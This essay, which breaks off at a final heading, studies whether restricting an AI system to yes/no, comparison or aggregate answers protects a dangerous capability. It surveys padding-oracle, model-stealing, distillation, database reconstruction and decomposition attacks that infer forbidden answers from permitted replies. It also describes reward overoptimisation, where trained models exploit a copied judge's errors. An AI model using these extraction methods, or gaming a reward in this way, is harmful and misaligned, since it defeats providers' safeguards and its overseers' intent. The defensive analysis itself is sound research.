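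Older work on this problem was about speed. In *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) observed that finding solutions and deciding whether they exist are equivalent for computers that work one step at a time, but that this is less clear for computers that do many steps in parallel. A user who has to ask every question at once is in a similar position to the parallel computer.

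Wrong answers also increase the number of questions needed, but they don't prevent recovery. Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe's *Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting*, an earlier version of the work, considers a single hidden n-bit solution and a system that answers slightly more than half of all possible questions correctly. If the system gets a fraction 1/2 + ε right, a known method needs on the order of n/ε² questions to produce a short list that includes the solution. For a 40-bit solution and a system that is right 60% of the time, that is some multiple of 4,000 questions.

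### When yes/no answers do not lead to a solution

For some problems, even unlimited yes/no answers also appear not to help. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, proved under one assumption that NP contains a problem with no efficient search-to-decision reduction. They assumed that some yes/no problems cannot be solved in double-exponential time (roughly 2^(2^n) steps for an input of length n), even though their "yes" answers can be verified in that time. The result offers no protection for NP-complete problems, such as timetabling, because they all have efficient search-to-decision reductions.

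Bellare and Goldwasser constructed their problem for the proof, but they also suggest a natural candidate, the question "Is x a square modulo N?" For example, 29 is a square modulo 35 because 8 × 8 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 35. Suppose a system answers this question for any x and N. For a large N with unknown factors, nobody knew how to use those answers to factor N, and the known ways of proving that x is a square required the ability to factor N. If users could instead ask "Does x have a square root below k?", they could find a root by repeatedly halving the range, just as with the factors.

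Cryptographers rely on a similar difference in gap Diffie–Hellman groups. A group here is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying them. One person picks a secret number a and publishes g^a, where g is a public element, and another picks a secret number b and publishes g^b. In a gap group, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed element equals g^(ab), but cryptographers believe that computing g^(ab) from the published elements is infeasible on ordinary computers. Some digital signatures depend on this difference, which lets everyone verify a signature but only the holder of the secret number make one.

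This candidate check stays safe even though users can run it as often as they like. Only one element out of perhaps 2^256 is correct, the check doesn't reveal whether a wrong guess is close, and no known method of generating candidates does better than guessing. The check must also accept only whole elements, because if users could ask about each bit of the answer separately, about 256 questions would reveal it.

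Sometimes asking "Does a solution exist?" is useless because the answer is always "yes". In any group of 367 people, two share a birthday, so asking whether such a pair exists doesn't help find it. Russell Impagliazzo and co-authors proved that, in an idealized setting, some search problems that always have a solution are not equivalent in difficulty to any yes/no problem. Here too, a differently worded question can narrow the search, such as whether two of the first 200 people share a birthday.

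### Error messages that answer questions

The best-known practical failures of this kind involved yes/no answers that nobody had intended to offer. RSA is an encryption system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Boneh's *Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem* describes how web servers and browsers used it to protect traffic. A server that received an encrypted message decrypted it, checked that the result had the right format, and returned an error if it did not. The error seemed harmless because it revealed only one bit and nothing about what the encrypted message said.

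In 1998, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this bit was enough to decrypt messages. An attacker could intercept an encrypted message and send the server many altered versions of it. Each reply of "valid" or "invalid" ruled out some possibilities for the original, until only one was left. In 2002, Serge Vaudenay found a similar weakness in another common encryption method. An attacker could recover a message one byte at a time, so the number of queries grew only in proportion to its length, as with a combination lock that confirms each digit separately. Cryptographers call a system that leaks this kind of answer a padding oracle, after the filler that gives a message its required format.

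The server's question never changed, and the attacker couldn't write a new one. Control over the input was enough, as it was with satisfiability.

The fix is for the server to return the same error after the same delay for every failure, so that neither the text nor the timing reveals the result of the format check. Newer designs also attach a code that lets the server detect and reject altered messages before decrypting them, so the attacker no longer controls the input. But old designs persisted. Bernstein, Heninger and Lange note in *Cryptanalytic threats to RSA* that a 2008 internet standard kept the vulnerable format for compatibility, and that researchers found in 2012 that Bleichenbacher's attack still worked on some security tokens and on Estonian identity cards.

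A provider that sells yes/no answers can make everything about its responses uniform except the answers themselves. If the lock system refuses a question only when the true answer is "yes", users will learn to read a refusal as "yes". Separate messages for "photograph unreadable" and "question not allowed" may also reveal how far the system got before it stopped.

### Fixed predicates and user-written ones

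If users can write their own yes/no questions, they can extract a short solution one bit at a time, so for such solutions the interface is close to open generation. A user who halves the remaining possibilities with each question can find a four-digit combination within 14 questions, and a cap low enough to prevent this would leave honest users with very few questions. Banning particular wordings is unlikely to work either, because there are many ways to ask for the same bit.

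A fixed predicate about something the user can't alter is much safer. "Could a stranger open this lock within a minute?" has one correct answer for each lock, so asking it a thousand times reveals no more than asking once. If the provider offers ten such predicates, the answers contain at most ten bits about any one lock. In the worst case, those ten bits would still raise the chance of guessing a four-digit combination from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10, so the provider should choose predicates whose answers reveal little about the combination. The drawback is that the system can answer only the questions the provider thought of.

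The hard cases are those where the yes/no question is fixed but users write the input, and some of these questions look harmless. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (Tan and Vasudevan, 2026) considers a hidden string of bits and a public list of outputs. Each output is computed by applying the same small rule to the bits at a few randomly chosen positions in the string, and the list shows which positions were used. The only yes/no question is whether the outputs came from a hidden string or are random.

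That question isn't about any particular bit, but a user can find out whether two hidden bits are equal by randomly swapping their positions in the list. Swapping equal bits changes nothing, so the outputs still fit the list, but swapping different bits worsens the fit and makes "yes" slightly less likely. The user can recover the whole string by comparing the first bit with each of the others over many sets of outputs. This works even if the system's answers are only a little better than chance, although the user then needs more outputs and succeeds less often.

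Earlier reductions for these functions worked only if flipping one particular input always flipped the rule's output. Tan and Vasudevan removed that condition, so rules that had seemed safe from this approach no longer were. A provider that relies on a fixed predicate because nobody has found a reduction runs the risk that someone later will.

Controlling the inputs can reduce that risk. The lock system could accept a serial number and look up the lock in the manufacturer's records, instead of accepting a photograph that the user may have edited. The scheduling system could report whether a school's registered requirements can be met, without letting users add conditions. The school would learn whether to keep looking for a timetable, but nobody could use the answers to build one.

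## Answering only which of two options is better

A school that has drafted two timetables may only want to know which one to use. A comparison query answers that, but it doesn't reveal how good either timetable is, how much better one is than the other, or whether a third would beat both. The system picks one even if both drafts break the rules.

### Ranking a fixed list

Finding the best of 20 options takes 19 comparisons. The user compares the first two, then compares the winner with the next option, and so on. Fewer comparisons can't be enough, because 19 options have to be ruled out and each comparison rules out only one.

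A full ranking takes more comparisons. Twenty options have 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18, and k answers can distinguish at most 2^k of them. The base-2 logarithm of 20! is about 61.1, so the user needs at least 62 comparisons. A sorting method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 62 for 20 options, whereas comparing every pair would take 190.

If the options are 20 locks on sale, a thief can learn at most their ranking from comparisons, and the ranking doesn't show how to open any of them.

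Users who write their own options can get more from the model. Someone whose generator is right 0.1% of the time could produce 2,300 candidates, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts with a checker, and find the best in 2,299 comparisons. If a correct candidate always beats a wrong one, the winner will be correct whenever any of the candidates is. The user still needs another way to find out whether the winner works.

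### Varying the winner and asking again

Suppose an AI system can predict how good a machine's coffee will be at any water temperature from 80 to 100 °C and any brewing time from 10 to 60 seconds. The best settings are 93 °C and 28 seconds, but users can only submit two pairs of settings at a time, and the interface returns the better pair.

The user keeps the time fixed and compares 90 °C with 91 °C. If quality rises to a single peak and then falls, a win for 91 °C means that the best temperature is 91 °C or higher. Next, 95 °C beats 96 °C, then 93 °C beats 94 °C, and finally 93 °C beats 92 °C, so 93 °C is best. This search takes at most five comparisons to find the best temperature to the degree, and at most six to find the best time to the second. Eleven comparisons can therefore find the best of 1,071 combinations. If the best temperature depends on the brewing time, the user has to alternate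 between the two searches until neither setting changes.

Opticians fit glasses in much the same way, asking "better or worse?" until they arrive at a prescription that the patient couldn't have written down. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) use this example in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* to motivate their study of what comparisons alone can achieve. They consider minimizing a bowl-shaped quantity that depends on n settings, using T comparisons. If every comparison has the same better-than-even chance of being correct, their method shrinks the error exponentially in √(T/n), and no method can shrink it faster than exponentially in T/n.

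Progress is much slower if comparisons become less reliable as the options get closer. With ordinary (Gaussian) measurement noise, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The error would shrink at the same rate if the user could see noisy scores, so hiding the scores doesn't change this rate.

Tuning hundreds of settings one at a time is slow. It is faster to follow the gradient, which gives the combination of small changes that improves the result fastest. Zhang and Li's *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions* (2024) showed how to find the gradient's direction from comparisons, and *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (2024), by Tao, Zhang and colleagues, incorporated and extended that work. One comparison between the current settings and slightly altered ones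 shows roughly whether the change improves or worsens the result. With n settings, on the order of n log(1/ε) comparisons give the gradient's direction to within an error of ε, and Tao and colleagues proved that no method can succeed with fundamentally fewer. Testing a direction that the user has already guessed takes a number of comparisons that doesn't grow with n.

Comparisons can't show how steep the slope is, because doubling every score would leave every answer the same. Accelerated methods, the fastest standard ones, use the steepness to decide how far to move. Zhang and Li left open whether these methods could work with only comparisons. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) showed that they can. In each round, its method estimates the best direction and searches along it for the best point. It then searches a plane that combines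 this point with the directions from earlier rounds.

Their result covers smooth convex functions, which have no sudden changes in slope and no false valleys. The table compares methods for a problem with d = 100 settings and A = 2,000, which corresponds to shrinking the largest possible starting error by a factor of 1,000. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so real counts would be higher.

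| What each query returns | Method | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better option | Zhang and Li, following the gradient | dA | 200,000 |
| The better option | Zhang and Li, cutting away regions | d² | 10,000 |
| The better option | Richtárik and Mahran | d√A | about 4,500 |
| Exact scores | Best possible | d√A | about 4,500 |

One bit per query is therefore nearly as useful as an exact score for problems of this kind. A provider that replaces scores with comparisons lengthens the search by only a logarithmic factor.

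### What slows the search down

All of these methods rely on near misses scoring better than distant ones, so they fail if "better" means only "opens the lock".

Many real problems are smooth but have several peaks, so a user who improves the current winner step by step can get stuck on a low one. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for such problems that finds a point where the slope is at most ε, using on the order of n²/ε^1.5 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. That point may be far from the best solution. When the function isn't smooth either, even that goal has to be weakened, and *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) gives the first guarantees for noisy comparisons.

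Finding a direction takes at least a few comparisons per setting, so a problem with a million settings would need millions of comparisons for each step. But *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* shows that a simple method, which tries small random changes and keeps those that win, can need fewer comparisons when only a few directions matter. A provider that judges its protection by the number of settings could therefore overestimate it.

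Noise protects the capability only if the user can't average it out. If each answer is correct 60% of the time, independently of the others, the user can repeat a question about 130 times and take the majority, which will be right 99% of the time. The provider could prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same pair, but the user could then ask about slightly different pairs.

Near-ties decided almost at random are a bigger obstacle. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) studies comparisons whose reliability depends smoothly on the gap between the two options. It proves that, for smooth functions, estimating how the odds of winning change with each setting to within ε takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. With exact comparisons, halving the error in the gradient's direction takes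 only about d more comparisons.

This suggests that a provider could randomize its answers when two options are nearly equal. Honest users would lose little, because it hardly matters which of those options they choose. But the odds depend on the gap between the options, so a user who repeats a question can estimate the gap from how often each option wins, which exact comparisons never reveal. This much noise also doesn't make searching impossible. In *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025) used noisy comparisons to tune a simulated control system.

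Averaging over different cases can hide the right direction. Suppose a user compares two cups of coffee brewed at different temperatures, both from the same type of bean, which is chosen at random from two types with equal probability. Changing the temperature greatly improves the coffee from one type but slightly spoils the other. The change wins half the time, as it would if the improvement were slight and the damage great. Chen and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that exact comparisons of random cases may not show whether a change helps on average, no matter how many the user collects.

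The user also needs options worth comparing. Someone adjusting a coffee machine can create options by turning its dials, but a written plan has no dials, and submitting two useless plans reveals only which is better. To improve a plan, the user needs a source of plausible changes, such as the language models that rewrite programs in AlphaEvolve.

### Training a model on the verdicts

Users running a search must query the provider's system at every step. They can also save the verdicts and train their own model on them, after which they no longer need the provider's system. AI developers routinely do this with human verdicts in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

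The developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, with a verdict on which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer 3 points ahead wins 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded verdicts as well as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

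Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making each winner more probable relative to the loser than it was before training. Either method produces a generator, even though the verdicts contain no solutions.

Sometimes a few comparisons are enough to teach a skill. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which a person made in less than an hour. The person only had to recognize which clip looked more like a backflip and didn't need to know how the robot's joints should move.

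Each comparison still leaks at most one bit, so even 100,000 comparisons leak at most 12.5 kilobytes, a tiny amount next to the billions of numbers in a large language model. Most of what the trained model can do must therefore come from the model the user started with and the options they wrote. Verdicts help a hostile user most when their own model already produces good answers occasionally, because training can make those answers common. They help much less if the model never produces a good answer.

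### Copying a model through its answers

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues used models' answers to copy models hosted by Amazon and BigML. One simple type of model multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The weights and the constant are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries that return exact probabilities give enough equations to solve for them. Returning only the predicted category made copying slower but didn't prevent it.

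In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They used the probabilities that the interface returned and an option that let callers make chosen words more or less likely. They also showed that the option alone would be enough, at a higher cost, if the interface revealed only the most likely word. Each query would then in effect compare two words, and the user could measure the gap between them by adjusting one word's likelihood until the answer changed.

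Large-scale copying now usually means distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes unauthorized campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, which generated more than 16 million exchanges in total with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports further campaigns by seven companies. The largest, by Alibaba, reportedly generated more than 151 million exchanges over three months. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

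Most of these campaigns sought full answers and the reasoning behind them, which a comparison interface wouldn't provide, but some also sought judgements. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers, and the later report describes Zhipu and Xiaomi using Claude to judge the quality of answers. An interface that returned only the better of two answers could still have provided some of these judgements.

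Less revealing answers seem to produce weaker copies. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The models scored 80.4% after training on the full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries of it. A copy trained only on verdicts would probably be even weaker, but these figures don't show by how much.

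Limiting comparisons to harmless subjects may not be enough either. Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help someone reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. That finding is about copies trained on full exchanges, though, and training on verdicts alone should transfer less of that ability.

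### When the copied judge is wrong

A reward model trained on a limited number of verdicts is an imperfect copy of the original judge, and a generator trained to score well on it will also learn to exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the original judge, trained smaller ones on its verdicts, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the scores from the original judge rose at first and then fell.

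When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the copied judge scored highest, the true score followed a simple curve:

gain in true score = d(α − βd).

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the copied judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Larger copied judges and more verdicts generally gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the copied judges were barely better than chance, so a low limit on comparisons could prevent this kind of training even if it still let someone tune a coffee machine.

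The problem also occurs without a separate judge. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that direct preference optimization and similar methods also get worse when pushed too far, often before the model has seen all the training pairs once. A hostile user can reduce the damage, though. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several copied judges and counted an answer as good only if every judge scored it highly, or if the judges largely agreed. This almost eliminated the decline when they used the judges to pick the best of many answers.

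Continued access to the original judge also helps, because the user can ask for verdicts on the answers that fool the copy. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training for this reason. When they used only comparisons gathered at the start, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

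## Limiting what many answers reveal together

A statistical database holds records about individuals but answers only questions about groups, such as how many people have a given trait or how much they earn in total. Researchers have studied these databases longer than any other restricted query interface and have found many ways to combine harmless answers into a harmful one.

Suppose a company lets its staff look up the total salary of any group of five or more colleagues. The eight people in the design team earn $560,000 between them, and the seven who joined before March earn $498,000. Anyone who subtracts one total from the other learns that Ana, the only one who joined later, earns $62,000. Privacy researchers call this a differencing attack. A larger minimum group size doesn't prevent it, because groups of 800 and 799 work just as well.

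Other combinations are harder to spot. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with four employees, W, X, Y and Z, some of whom belong to a union. The database reports one member among W, X and Y, one among Y and Z, and one among X and Z. If X were a member, Z would not be, so Y would have to be, and the first group would have two members. X is therefore not a member, which means that Z is, Y isn't and W is. If the same three totals were sums of money, many different amounts would fit them. The answers reveal who belongs only because the user knows that each value is 0 or 1, so judging whether an answer is safe requires considering what users already know.

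### When a refusal is an answer

With query auditing, a provider keeps a record of its answers and refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would let a user deduce restricted information. The method is attractive because the answers the provider does give are exact, but users can also learn from the refusals.

Shmatikov illustrates this with an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Three people have secret values, and an auditing program refuses any question whose answer would reveal any of those values. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest value and is refused. If the largest value were 7, the program could safely answer, because any of the three people might have it. The answer would reveal a person's value only if the largest were 5, since all three values would then have to be 5. The refusal therefore tells the user all three values.

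A refusal can leak information even when it is the first reply the user gets. Suppose the values lie between 0 and 100, and the program refuses any question that would reveal one of them to within 1. If it refuses to add the first two values, both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. If it then reports that the second and third values add up to 50, the second can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50.

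In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a fix called simulatable auditing. The program decides whether to refuse by using only the questions and earlier answers, without looking at the data. If the user asks for the largest value after learning that the sum is 15, the program checks whether any three values with that sum would make the answer revealing. Three fives would, so it refuses whatever the actual values are. The user could have predicted the refusal by doing the same calculation, so they learn nothing from it. However, the program also refuses when the values are 2, 4 and 9, even though the answer would be harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a later method that also handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

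The same distinction applies to the filters that AI providers use. A filter that checks the model's draft reply bases its decision on the answer, so a block reveals to the user that the model had a dangerous answer. A filter that checks only the question and the earlier conversation doesn't leak this information, but it has to refuse some questions that would have had harmless answers.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

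Instead of refusing, a database can add a random error, or noise, to each answer. Subtracting one salary total from another then no longer gives Ana's exact salary. But in 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors give little protection against a user who asks many questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof.

Suppose each of 1,000 people has a secret bit, such as whether they belong to a union. An attacker knows who is in the database and can ask how many people in any chosen subset have a 1. The attacker asks about every possible subset, and every answer is within 50 of the truth. The attacker then picks any assignment of bits whose counts are all within 50 of the answers.

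That assignment can be wrong about at most 200 people. If it were wrong about more, it would make the same mistake about more than 100 of them, for example by giving them 0s when they have 1s. The attacker has asked about exactly that group. Its true count is more than 100 and its count under the assignment is 0, so no answer can be within 50 of both. The attacker can therefore recover 80% of the secrets even when answers are off by up to 5% of the database.

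Nobody could ask 2^1000 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that works when the errors are well below √n. The attacker asks about a number of random subsets proportional to n. They then use linear programming, a standard method for problems with many simple constraints, to find numbers between 0 and 1 that fit the answers, and round each to 0 or 1. The number of people the attacker gets wrong grows at most in proportion to the square of the error. In a database of 10,000 people, counts with errors well below 100 would reveal nearly everyone's secret.

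Errors above √n do not guarantee privacy, though. A database that answered from a random half of its records and scaled up the results would prevent an attacker from recovering 75% of the secrets, but might reveal everything about the people in that half. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes that some kinds of question, such as histograms, allow strong privacy with errors far below √n. A histogram puts each person in exactly one group and counts the people in each group, so the attacker can't choose overlapping subsets.

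Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried the attack on Diffix, a commercial product whose maker, Aircloak, offered prizes for breaking it. Diffix allowed unlimited questions and added noise to each count. The noise grew with every condition in the question, so an attacker who specified a random subset by listing each person would get a useless answer. Cohen and Nissim avoided this problem by using short arithmetic conditions that each selected an effectively random set of clients.

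They attacked a dataset of real loans from a Czech bank in four batches of 73 to 142 clients. They already knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. For each batch they asked 3,500 questions and received counts with a typical error of 4, when √n was between 9 and 12. They classified all 455 loans correctly. In simulations with 100 records and the same amount of noise, about 1,150 questions gave 95% accuracy and about 2,050 gave 99%.

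Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic on columns that identify individuals. In 2020, another team reached more than 95% accuracy by using columns that identify people only in combination, and Aircloak banned more arithmetic. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues recount this in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) and point out that the new ban didn't necessarily prevent other attacks. A later version, which *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes, stopped users from choosing which people a count includes.

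### The dispute over the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau ran a much larger test on its own data. It published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single census blocks, some of which have only one resident. Before publishing, it had swapped some households' records between places to protect them. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild individual records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They report that an outsider could confirm from the tables alone that the rebuilt records for 97 million people, in 70% of the inhabited blocks, exactly matched the Bureau's records after swapping.

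Critics mostly dispute what this means for privacy. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, show that for over 90% of the population, the reconstruction takes little more than looking up published tables and subtracting. The rebuilt records contain no names, so the Bureau attached names by matching age and sex against a commercial file. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4% of people are unique by sex and age group, so most matches must be arbitrary choices among similar neighbours. They also call the Bureau's confirmation of the matches circular, because the identifier that confirmed them came from the commercial file. They add that there is no documented case of anyone identifying a real person from the published census tables.

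Two other objections are weaker against the newer analysis. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. That can't be true of the blocks where the tables themselves confirm the reconstruction. The other objection is that guessing works nearly as well. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, by Ruggles and Van Riper, reports that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is right for 77.8% of people. But Abowd and colleagues also looked at the 3.4 million people for whom that guess is wrong, and the reconstruction let an attacker infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

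The tables revealed individual records on a large scale, but how often an outsider could have matched a record to the right name is still disputed.

### Differential privacy and the query budget

For the 2020 census, the Bureau turned to differential privacy, which limits how much any answer can depend on one person. A method of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers,

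chance that the answer from D is in S ≤ e^ε × chance that the answer from D′ is in S.

*Auditing Private Prediction* defines ε as a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. When ε is 0.1, the probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the answer reveals very little about Ana's record, even to someone who knows every other record. Adding random noise of about 1/ε to a count can meet this condition, because one person changes a count by at most 1.

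If noise is drawn independently for each answer, the factors of e^ε multiply. Since (e^ε)^k = e^(kε), k answers with a limit of ε each have a combined limit of at most kε, even when each query is chosen using earlier answers. A provider can therefore set a total, called the query budget, deduct ε for each answer and stop when nothing is left. A budget of 1 allows ten counts with errors of about 10 each, or a hundred with errors of about 100 each.

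The rule works like the 2^k ceiling on yes/no answers, with e^ε in place of 2. Twenty answers at ε = 0.01 can multiply the chance of guessing one person's record by at most 1.22, assuming the user already knows the other records.

Adding up the ε values of individual answers often overstates how much they can reveal together. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01 each, addition gives a total of 100. A more refined rule gives about 6 if the provider accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

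The budget is a policy choice, and there is constant pressure to raise it. Muralidhar and Ruggles quote the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, as suggesting values between 0.01 and about 1.1. The Census Bureau started with 4.2, but data users complained about the accuracy of its trial releases, and it settled on 39.91 for data about individuals. At that level, e^ε is about 2 × 10^17, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. Abowd and colleagues nevertheless found that the 2020 system defends against reconstruction-based attacks. The noise can therefore help against a known attack even if the formal guarantee no longer rules out a better one.

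In June 2026, the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau from adding statistical noise to its data to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. If answers have to be exact, the Bureau can limit what they reveal only by publishing fewer or less detailed ones. Its officials have since conceded that they won't be able to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the losses could include American Community Survey data that health researchers rely on.

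### Why a capability is harder to hide than a record

Differential privacy hides only what depends on one person's record, not what would be equally apparent without that record. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* uses this distinction to argue against the Census Bureau. It demonstrates a simple way to infer people's characteristics from census data and argues that this is not an attack, because census data is supposed to enable such inferences.

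A dangerous capability is general knowledge of this kind. The lock-opening system might have learned from millions of photographs, and leaving out any one of them would hardly change the combinations it finds. Its developer could therefore, in principle, train it with differential privacy without stopping it from opening locks.

Databases are also easier to protect than many capabilities because their honest and hostile users want different things. An analyst who wants a count from 10,000 people's records can usually tolerate an error of 100, which is enough to hide whether any one person is in the count. A locksmith and a thief, by contrast, both want the same four-digit code, so noise that hides it from the thief also hides it from the locksmith.

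A budget for a dangerous capability therefore has to measure progress towards a forbidden answer instead of the influence of a record.

### Measuring progress towards a forbidden answer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, developed such a measure for language models. Most safety tests look for a single forbidden output, but Glukhov and colleagues consider a user who infers the forbidden answer from permitted replies without ever asking for it. In their tests, this approach revealed more forbidden information than a standard jailbreak and triggered safety filters less often.

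They define *impermissible information leakage* by comparing how much probability the user gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) ).

The logarithm measures how much the user's confidence has grown, and multiplying by p(after) gives more weight to users who end up close to certain. For example, rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with base-2 logarithms the first scores about 2.9 and the second about 0.03. If a forbidden question has several correct answers, the total is the sum of their scores. Becoming confident in a wrong answer doesn't count as leakage. This is the main difference from mutual information, the usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

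A system provides *(k, ε)-information censorship* if the expected leakage from any k questions is at most ε for every set of starting user beliefs the provider has considered. Starting beliefs matter because users who already know more can often learn more from the same reply.

Glukhov and colleagues then ask what happens when a system that leaks at most ε per reply gives k replies. They assume that the system can't see the earlier exchanges, because a user can start a new conversation each time. Their composition theorem says that

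total leakage ≤ kε + dependence between the replies.

The last term adds up how much information each reply shares with the earlier ones once the forbidden answer is fixed. If the replies are then independent, the term is zero and the rule is the same as for differential privacy. Otherwise it can be the larger part of the total. Suppose one reply is a random number, 8052, and another is 2761, which is a lock's combination with 8052 added digit by digit, ignoring carries. Each reply leaks nothing on its own, because it fits all 10,000 combinations equally well. A provider that scored each reply separately and added the scores would therefore calculate a total leak of zero, even though the two replies together reveal the combination, 4719.

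A language model's replies often depend on one another. For example, one reply may explain a term that another uses. Differential privacy avoids this problem by adding independent noise to every answer.

### What the guarantee costs honest users

To show that such a guarantee is possible, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomised response, a method that lets people answer embarrassing survey questions without giving themselves away. With probability t, the system returns the model's real reply. Otherwise it returns something safe, such as a blank. The highest probability that keeps the expected leakage within ε is

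t = ε / (the most that one uncensored reply could leak),

or 1 if that is smaller. The blanks come at random, so unlike an auditor's refusals they reveal nothing.

A blank is useless to an honest user, so the system's expected usefulness is t times that of the uncensored model. For example, suppose a single reply could leak up to 2 bits, and the provider wants to leak at most 1 bit over 100 questions. Even if the replies are independent, each may leak only 0.01 bits, so t is 0.005 and an honest user would get a real reply to one question in 200.

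The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because it limits only the average. Each reply is either complete or blank, and a user who asks 100 questions has about a 39% chance of getting at least one complete reply, which might be the one they needed.

A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit that applies to all of them. For any single reply,

honest user's gain ≤ ε + uncertainty that the forbidden answer would leave + information about permitted answers.

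The proof divides what the honest user learns into the part that is also relevant to the forbidden question and the part that isn't. The mechanism limits how much the first part can reveal about a forbidden answer, and the second part can't exceed the uncertainty the user would still have after learning the forbidden answer. The bound must hold for every forbidden question the provider has listed.

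The forbidden answer would fully answer the locksmith's question, so the middle term is zero and the system can offer hardly any help. If a shopper asks whether a lock will rust, the bound leaves room for a full answer, because the combination contains no information about rust. A restricted query form works best when the provider can find questions like this, which honest users need answered and hostile users gain little from. When both groups need the same knowledge, no choice of noise or wording can help one without helping the other.

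Providers can't yet calculate these quantities for a real language model. The worst case covers every combination of k questions, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes harder to find as the number of combinations grows. Calculating it also requires a list of forbidden questions and an estimate of what hostile users believe. The researchers measured leakage with multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is known and a model's confidence in it is easy to read.

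### Whose questions count

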